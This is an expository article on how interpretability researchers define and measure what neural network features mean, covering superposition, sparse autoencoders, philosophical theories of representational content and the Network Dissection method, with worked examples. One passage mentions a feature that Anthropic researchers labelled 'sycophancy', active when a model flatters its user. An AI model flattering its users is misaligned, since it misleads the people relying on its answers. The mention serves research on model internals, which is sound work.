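# How researchers define and measure the meaning of neural network features

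## What a feature is and what "semantic" can mean

In neural network research, a feature is a part of a network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something in the input, such as a dog in a photograph or legal language in a text. Claims about what features stand for are common in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside. These claims are hard to check because nobody writes features into a network by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, and researchers then try to work out what the parts respond to. Over the past decade or so, they have devised many ways to score a claim like "this part means dog". How much a score proves depends on what "feature" and "semantic" mean, and the literature uses both words loosely.

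### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, and each neuron computes one number on that new list. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with three incoming numbers, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. ReLU leaves this sum unchanged because it is positive, so the neuron's activation on this input is 0.666. The activation varies with the input, and researchers base any claim about what the neuron means on the pattern of high and low activations over many inputs.

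A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), Bau contrasts two views of how a layer represents information. In the local view, each neuron represents its own variable, while in the distributed view, many neurons jointly represent each variable, so finding a variable requires looking at directions in the space. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron. The weighted sum of the activations, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, gives one number per input, as a single neuron does. A neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 on its own axis and 0 on all the others.

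The best-known evidence for meaningful directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Findings like this led to the linear representation hypothesis. Informally, the hypothesis is that networks represent properties as directions, and represent several properties at once by adding their directions, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. It finds good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one.

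In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that his team's earlier wording had combined two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that features combine by addition and intensify by scaling. He considers the second claim the important one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had challenged the first, and it cites earlier work on small models that represent their inputs as circles and lattices. If a network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week would look like one continuous shape rather than seven separate arrows, but addition and scaling could still work.

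The case for studying single neurons depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random invertible transformation to a word embedding and reverse it in the next layer's weights. The network would behave exactly as before with completely different axes, so there is no reason to expect any one axis to mean anything. A layer with a ReLU is different because the function acts on each axis separately, so rotating the axes would change the result. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one.

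### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even in those layers, many neurons each respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call neurons that respond to only one kind of input monosemantic.

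The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen in very small networks trained on artificial data. In the simplest case, a single number stores two features, A with weight 1 and B with weight −1. The number is 1 when only A is present and −1 when only B is present, so applying one ReLU to the number and another to its negative shows which feature was present. When both are present, the number is 0 and both are lost. This loss adds little error on average if A and B rarely occur together.

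A larger experiment had a network represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit arrows, a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two arrows. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and subtracting a small constant beforehand makes it remove the 0.31 as well. Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing from sharing dimensions this way, and a purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Large layers can store many more features than they have dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular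 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If a layer is in superposition, its neurons have to be polysemantic, because each neuron's axis overlaps with several features' directions. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the network is always right in A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list two other ways this can happen: feature directions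 may be perpendicular to one another but tilted away from the neurons, and noise during training may spread one feature over several neurons. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

If a layer's vector really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It has two equations. The encoder computes how active each feature *i* is on an activation vector *x*:

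fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, b and cᵢ are constants, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most of the activations to zero. Fixing the length of the directions stops the SAE from reducing the penalty just by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match.

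For example, a layer might have two neurons and an SAE with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, and all constants are zero. If the layer produces the vector (−1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes −1.2 for feature 1, 0.72 + 1.28 = 2 for feature 2, and 0.72 − 1.28 = −0.56 for feature 3. ReLU turns the two negative values into 0. The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), a perfect copy with one active feature. The first neuron's value alone could not distinguish feature 2 from feature 3, because both directions have −0.6 as their first entry. But if features 1 and 2 occur together at strength 1, the vector is (0.4, 0.8). The encoder then computes 0.4 for each of them, less than half the true strength, so the method relies heavily on features being rare.

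Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Many of these features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary (Bricken and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072), and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that the resulting decomposition is not unique. The training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activations and few active features, so showing that an SAE feature means something takes separate evidence.

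### Three working definitions of "feature"

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were content with none of them.

One definition is that a feature is any function of the input. This is far too broad, because "cat" would be a feature, but so would "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. The definition also leaves out that the same features reliably appear in different networks, which is what made them interesting.

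A feature can also be defined as a property people can understand. This definition fits all the examples that prompted the research, but it limits what a network can represent to what people can understand. Elhage and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If it relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had yet described, that structure would surely still count as a feature.

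"Toy Models of Superposition" favors defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify, since they appear in one capable vision model after another. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. A more serious problem, described in a footnote, is that even arbitrarily large networks in the paper's toy models can keep a large share of their features in superposition. Any given feature should eventually get its own neuron, but nobody knows how large the network must be or can train it to find out. The definition therefore works for features that researchers have already seen in dedicated neurons, but gives little help with the far more common ones that they only suspect exist.

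Later authors have not agreed on a definition. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people can interpret them. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, require the least. They define a feature as a subspace of the representation and treat whether it means anything as an empirical question. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for the units of an SAE.

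Some of these definitions treat a feature as a property of the input, and others treat it as a part of the network. Philosophers call the first content and the second the vehicle. Using separate terms is safer for measurement. A unit is any part of a network that yields one number per input, such as a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature. A feature is a unit being studied as a possible carrier of meaning. A concept is a property of inputs that people can name or label. Under these definitions, a feature may not match any concept, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

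### Three uses of "semantic"

"Semantic" is also used inconsistently. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, complained that some authors call a representation semantic when it matches a category people recognise, while others apply the word to any way in which a network divides up its inputs. They prefer the first use, in which whether a unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) similarly uses a "semanticity" score to measure how accurately people name a vision model's feature. It rightly records their confidence separately, since people confidently misname some features.

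In the broader sense, "semantic" describes any internal division of inputs. An advantage of this definition is that it includes distinctions that no human language marks. But calling a particular neuron semantic in this way is almost uninformative, because every neuron whose activation varies divides inputs somehow, and no experiment could show that such a neuron lacks meaning in this sense.

"Semantic" can also refer to content as opposed to surface form. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) requires that two paraphrases produce nearly the same internal representation and that a sentence with a different meaning produce a clearly different one. The second condition is needed because a unit that never changes would pass the first. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian as a test case, since people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters.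 The two versions of a sentence have the same meaning but share no tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. In Google's Gemma models, 58% of the SAE features active on either version were active on both, against 28% for unrelated sentences in the two scripts, a gap that shared tokens cannot explain. However, the test used only 30 sets of sentences, and many of the features did change with the script.

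A unit can be semantic in one of these senses and not in another. A unit that fires on the word "the" matches a category anyone can name, but it responds only to form, not to meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a less obvious case, involving 248 candidate reasoning features from SAEs that the simple insertion of associated tokens could not explain. When a language model searched for counterexamples, none of the 248 was confirmed as a genuine reasoning feature. They fired on text that used the phrasing of reasoning but contained none, and they did not fire when the same kind of reasoning was worded differently. A researcher reading their typical examples could have labelled them "reasoning" in good faith.

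### Four choices behind every measurement

To test whether part of a network means "dog", a researcher first has to choose a unit, such as a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature. The results can differ between units from the same layer, and a poor result for one neuron does not show that the layer lacks the information.

Properties such as "dog", "dog's snout", "furry animal" and the written word "dog" appear together in most collections of examples, so a unit that tracks one will look much like a unit that tracks another.

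Whether researchers can tell if a unit responds to "dog" or to "furry animal" depends on which inputs they examine. They often look only at the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Elhage and colleagues warn that many language-model neurons seem to respond to a single pattern at high activations but respond to other patterns at lower ones. Ordinary text may also contain too few examples that distinguish "dog" from "furry animal", in which case researchers have to construct them.

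In scoring how well a concept matches a unit, Anthropic distinguishes specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the unit fires, from sensitivity, the chance that the unit fires when the concept is present. If a unit fires on 100 texts, 90 of them about dogs, and the collection contains 1,000 texts about dogs, its specificity is 90% and its sensitivity is 9%. Both scores describe only what occurs alongside the unit's activity. Joshi and colleagues insist on also distinguishing between showing that a concept can be read off the activations and showing that changing the activations changes the output. A unit could score perfectly on specificity and sensitivity even if the rest of the network didn't use it.

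## Philosophical conditions for saying that an internal state represents something

If a unit in a neural network tracks dogs well but the rest of the network doesn't use it, it is unclear whether the unit means "dog". Philosophers have long argued over the same question about brains, where they ask what makes a brain state about one thing and not another. They call an answer a theory of content. The choice of theory affects what researchers need to measure, because some theories require only correlations, while others require experiments on the running network or facts about how it was trained.

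### Vehicle and content

On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle (what does the representing) and the streets are the content (what is represented). A single paper may use "feature" for both, as the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows with two influential examples. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which can be true only if features are parts of the network, but in the same paper they described neurons that recognise "dog related features" such as heads, which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, but they also call curve detectors features.

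*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this ambiguity conflates two research questions. One is what a model represents, for example whether a language model represents causes and effects in the world or only patterns in the use of words. The other is which parts of the model do the representing, such as single neurons or directions. An experiment can answer one without answering the other. If a direction picks out dogs better than any neuron does, researchers have learned something about which parts do the representing, but the direction could still represent either "dog" or "furry animal".

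Vehicles and contents need not correspond one to one. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that the same activations can represent both a noun's number and the sentence's grammatical structure. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats.

### The disjunction problem

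The simplest theory of content is that a unit means whatever makes it fire. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that this cannot be right. Landau and Keren illustrate his objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) with a unit in an image classifier that fires on all 980 dogs in a picture collection, on all 20 horses photographed in poor light, and on nothing else. Most people would say that the unit means "dog" and made 20 mistakes, but under the simplest theory it means "dog or horse in poor light" and made no mistakes.

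Correlation cannot show that the unit represents "dog" rather than "dog or dim horse", because "dog or dim horse" fits its activity better, with a specificity of 100% compared with 98% for "dog". Any mistake can be removed in the same way, by adding the awkward case to the content with an "or". If a unit means whatever it correlates with, it can therefore never be wrong. More pictures would show more exactly when the unit fires, but not which of the firings are errors. Researchers who score the unit against pictures labelled "dog" have already decided that its responses to dim horses are errors.

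In neural networks, it is risky to rule out "dog or dim horse" as a real content just because it seems contrived. One Inception neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, an equally odd combination, and few researchers would count each of its responses to a car as a mistaken detection of a cat.

Correlation also doesn't determine whether a unit represents a distant cause of its firing or a nearer one. A dog reflects light, the light produces pixel values, and the pixel values make the unit fire, so the unit correlates with all three. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

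Baker and colleagues also describe a person who wears prism glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. Each location still produces a distinct brain state, so the person's brain states carry as much information about location as anyone else's. The amount of information therefore cannot explain why the person's visual system gets the location wrong.

### Content from function

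Influential teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, and that the state misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. They start from the idea that a function sets a standard for failure. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping led natural selection to preserve hearts. A heart that makes noise but doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning.

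Fred Dretske's version relies on learning. In his strict sense, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that a dog is present is 1. A state therefore cannot carry false information, so Dretske needs another way to allow for error. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, his solution is that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period. If only dogs activated a unit then, a later activation caused by a horse misrepresents the horse as a dog.

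Researchers can sometimes check this for a neural network by searching its training pictures for dim horses. If the unit fired on any, the probability of a dog when it fired was below 1, so the unit does not mean "dog". If there were no dim horses, the unit would presumably have fired on one had it been included, so its content depends on which pictures someone happened to collect.

Ruth Millikan's version puts more weight on what the rest of the system does with the state. A state means "dog" if it guides behaviour that succeeds when a dog is present, and if that success explains why evolution preserved the arrangement. The state could often respond to horses seen in dim light and still mean "dog", provided that those responses never contributed to the success.

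Functions may not be definite enough to fix content either. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their environment are mostly flies. According to Williams (2025) in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Nicholas Shea holds that the frog's task is to catch flies, or nutritious objects, because catching food is what stabilised the snapping. Karen Neander, discussing toads, holds that the perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. If the animal snaps at a passing pellet, it has made a mistake on Shea's view, while on Neander's it perceived the pellet accurately but got no food. Both views appeal to the same kind of evolutionary history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) attributes this kind of objection to Fodor (1990), and PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists it as the main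 objection to teleological theories of content.

Another objection is to grounding functions in history, as *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023) notes most teleosemanticists do. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. This Swampman would behave exactly like an ordinary person. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped it, so on a historical account its states have no functions and therefore no content.

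The neural network equivalent would be a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match those of a trained image classifier. On a strictly historical theory, only the trained network would have a unit that means "dog", even though every measurement of activations and every intervention would give the same result on both. The theory therefore implies that researchers cannot establish what a unit means by examining the network alone, and also have to know how the network came about.

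Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first. But once it acts and learns from feedback, some of its behaviours persist because they succeeded, and the states that guide them acquire content. Shea recognises three processes that can supply functions: natural selection, contribution to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback. Training a neural network is a form of learning from feedback, so a network's states can have functions without biological evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise argue that training counts as the kind of selection teleosemantics requires.

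This partly answers the question about dogs and horses. If the people who labelled the training pictures marked the dimly lit horses as horses, then the unit's firing on them made the classifier's answers worse, and training preserved the unit despite those cases. That favours the reading that the unit represents "dog". If the labellers also mistook the horses for dogs, training reinforced the unit's firing on both, and "whatever looks like a dog to the labellers" becomes a serious alternative.

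### Harding's three criteria

Harding takes conditions that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment on a language model. She treats the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs as the vehicle of representation, because a single activation vector is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. In her account, the pattern represents a property, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three criteria.

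**Information.** The activations must carry information about the property, so that knowing them reduces uncertainty about it. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the uncertainty about a word's class is 1 bit. If the activations make one of the two classes 90% likely for each word, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information. Researchers test for this by checking whether a probe can predict the property from activations it was not trained on.

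The network must **use** the information about the property to perform its task. Researchers test this by removing that information, leaving information about other properties intact, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number (singular or plural) changes this to 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99%, the change has nothing to do with number.

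**Misrepresentation.** The activations must be able to represent the property incorrectly. In Harding's invented example, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would alter the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

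No experiment can fully meet these requirements. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins and requires an intervention to work on every plausible probe. Researchers also cannot check that an intervention leaves every other property unchanged. Harding therefore treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree, and the criteria as building blocks for a theory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead uses the criteria as a definition.

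The misrepresentation test can distinguish "dog" from "dog or dim horse" as long as the task is fixed. For example, a classifier whose task is to name the animal might call a dim horse a dog. If its activations meant "dog", changing them to "not dog" should improve the answer. If they meant "dog or dim horse", they were already correct. But Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the network's history. If the task were only to detect four-legged animals, firing on the horse would cause no error, and the test would not favor "dog" over "dog or dim horse".

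### Must error be possible?

The argument for the misrepresentation criterion is that representations should help explain failures as well as successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that almost perfectly implements a procedure for checking whether two inputs are the same. For one pair of different inputs, the network behaves as if they matched and gives the wrong label. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents them as the same, and this may help explain the error.

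Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the criterion. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman treats these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

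Yetman uses maps of Toronto to argue against making misrepresentation a condition for representation. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably go the wrong way, while a map that is right only about the highways will work well for a driver who stays on them. Accuracy alone therefore can't explain success or failure, which also depend on how the system uses the representation.

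This objection is strong against tying accuracy closely to success, but weaker against requiring that error be possible. The highway map still misrepresents the other streets, since it shows them in the wrong places. Without a standard of error, Yetman's conditions also do little to settle whether the unit represents "dog" or "dog or dim horse", because it carries information about both. Yetman can accept this, since the paper is about whether language models have representations at all and is neutral on what they represent.

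Yetman also objects to Harding's reliance on a particular task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and a representation of dogs should likewise help explain behaviour across many tasks. This is a reason to repeat Harding's tests on several tasks before making a general claim about a unit.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives misrepresentation a different role. Information and use help determine what a state represents. The possibility of error does not, but an adequate theory of representation must allow for it. This seems the best approach. It rules out the theory that a unit represents whatever makes it fire, because under that theory the unit could never misrepresent anything. It also lets researchers say that a particular unit represents something without first finding a case where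 it misrepresents.

Chalmers doubts that either information or use is enough on its own. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves the content indeterminate. Baker and colleagues are more permissive about the word "representation". They distinguish studies that test whether a state carries information, whether that information is usable, and whether the system uses it, and they consider all three legitimate for different purposes. This is reasonable as long as researchers don't explain the network's behaviour with information they have only shown to be present.

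### Content from structure

According to structural theories, a set of internal states can represent a set of things in the world if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together and have strong connections to each other, so the connections form a kind of map. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this map to find a short path to a goal.

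The approach appeals to researchers who study language models because many of these models have been trained only on text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two English speakers send through it. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to represent one, however well it uses the word. But a text-only model might still arrange its states for colour words the way the colours are arranged. Williams cites a 2021 study that found a modest but statistically significant correspondence of this kind in three language models.

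A correspondence between an internal state and something in the world does not by itself establish what the state represents, because such correspondences are too easy to find. Suppose a model's activations for three historical events have the values 1, 2 and 3 along some direction. These values match the order of the events in time, but also the heights of any three mountains ranked from lowest to highest. Landau and Keren make the related point that when two models converge on similar internal geometry, this does not show what either one represents.

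Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, which Williams divides into two requirements. First, the processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. The shades of neurons, for example, might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the relations match the thing represented. Distances among a frog's brain states might by chance mirror distances among asteroids, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

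Williams finds some evidence for sensitivity in work by Merullo and colleagues. They took a vector that a language model adds to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. With China, for example, the model could then produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that some models rely on a relation between vectors.

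It is harder to show that a model succeeds because its internal states match the world. Its states for colours might help it only because they match how people use colour words, which in turn reflects the colours themselves. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

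To decide which task the model has, Williams uses Shea's idea that success is whatever the training process stabilised. Structural theories therefore also need an account of function. Initial training on text rewards predicting the probable next word, whether or not the resulting statement is true, which favours the word-prediction reading. Many models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Harding reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that this training gives models tasks involving the world. This depends largely on what the raters reward, since raters who had not heard about Kraków would still prefer "Warsaw".

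### Concepts and whole propositions

These theories could all explain how a network represents "dog", "capital" and "red" and still leave out much of what people want to know about it. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". These are propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false, or that a system can have as a goal. The system's attitude to a proposition also matters, since an AI system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war.

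Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to keep a log of the features active at each moment, but the log would not show how the concepts are combined. If a text mentions that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France, the log might contain "Greg", "Anna", "Italy", "France" and "lives in". It would contain the same items if Greg lived in France and Anna in Italy. A single unit could stand for a whole proposition, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own unit.

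Some features may not stand for concepts. Chalmers discusses a feature that Anthropic's researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. A person can flatter without thinking about flattery, and the feature may likewise reflect a behavioural tendency that the model does not represent.

Chalmers regards a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues as partial progress. One probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third determines which name the network has bound to which country. Together, the probes can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy." But researchers have to choose the kinds of name and relation in advance, and it is not obvious how to extend such probes from identifying what a network treats as true to identifying its goals.

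## Matching units to labelled concepts

Researchers can test whether a unit means "dog" by running thousands of images through the network and checking whether the unit fires where people have marked dogs. The test requires a concept dataset, in which people or models have labelled each input for named concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made this a standard procedure for image classifiers, and most later methods change one of its steps. Comparing a unit's activity with labels addresses only the first of Harding's three criteria, information.

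### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues needed images in which someone had marked where each concept appears. They merged five existing collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which has six kinds of label.

| Kind of label | Number of labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
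| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |

They give the total as 1,197 labels. The rows add up to more, presumably because some words appear under more than one kind.

Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The team merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left", and kept only labels with at least ten images. These choices limit what the method can find, so a unit that responded only to left legs could at best get the label "leg".

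### From activations to a score

The method applies to convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights to every patch of an image. The unit therefore yields a grid of activations, one for each position, and each position counts as a separate input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
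3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

If M(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x and L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, the formula is:

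IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Both sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same kind as the concept.

For example, the grid below shows a unit's activations on an image of 4 × 4 pixels. The six pixels labelled "dog" are in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **6** | **7** | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | **5** | **2** | 0 |
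| Row 4 | 0 | **3** | **2** | 0 |

With a threshold of 4, the unit marks four pixels, and three of them are on the dog. The union contains 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 pixels, so the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose a second image contains a dog of five pixels and the unit marks nothing there. Over both images, the intersection is still 3 pixels but the union grows to 12, so the IoU falls to 0.25. The unit's specificity over both images is 3/4 and its sensitivity is 3/11. Because 1/IoU = 1/specificity + 1/sensitivity − 1, a unit needs both high specificity and high sensitivity to get a high IoU.

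A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit marks as many pixels as the concept covers, only about 8% of the marked pixels need to fall on the concept. But the activation threshold also limits how high scores can be. If sky fills 10% of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, even if every marked pixel is sky. A unit that marked pixels at random would score about 0.005 on the same concept, so 0.04 is well above chance. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

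The threshold also affects which label a unit receives. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. At a lower threshold, where each unit marked more pixels, the best label for both was the colour brown. For each unit, the two labels describe different ranges of its activity, so neither is wrong.

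The best detectors scored far above the cut-off. In ResNet-152, a large classifier trained to recognise places, one unit had an IoU of 0.293 for "train" and another had 0.216 for "dog". A "dog" unit in a different classifier, GoogLeNet, scored 0.152 but also fired on horses. This is a real case of the disjunction problem, and IoU counts the horses as errors.

### Which concepts appear at which depth

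Zhou and colleagues had people describe the units of AlexNet, an older image classifier, in a version trained to recognise places. Other people checked the descriptions. The researchers then took the units with accepted descriptions and grouped them by kind of concept.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
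| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colour and texture detectors make up 96% of these units in the first layer but 18% in the last, where object detectors make up 59%. The other architectures the team tested also had more object and scene detectors in higher layers.

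The automatic labels were less reliable than the human ones. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. They accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the last, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels people had written. These figures cover only units that people could describe, so the success rate over all units could be lower.

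The concepts that units match also depend on what the network is trained to do. A network trained to add colour to grey images developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognise objects and trained it further to recognise places, 117 of the 256 units in its last layer changed label. Usually the old and new concepts looked alike in shape, texture or colour. One unit, for example, switched from white dogs to waterfalls. It may have responded partly to pale colour or texture from the start, which would make "dog" a poor description of it.

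### Rotating a layer

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual units in the upper layers were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, researchers would learn little about a unit by finding that it matches "dog", because almost any direction in the layer would match some concept.

Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units. In a layer with only two units, a 45° rotation would replace the activations a and b with 0.71a + 0.71b and 0.71b − 0.71a. If a tracked dogs and b tracked cars, each new unit would depend on both. With 256 units, each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since a network could undo it in its next step and produce the same outputs.

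The team then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector. The count was 80% lower in the rotated layer than in the original, and partial rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the count dropped in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a network on rotated activations, and it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a network retrained the same way without rotation.

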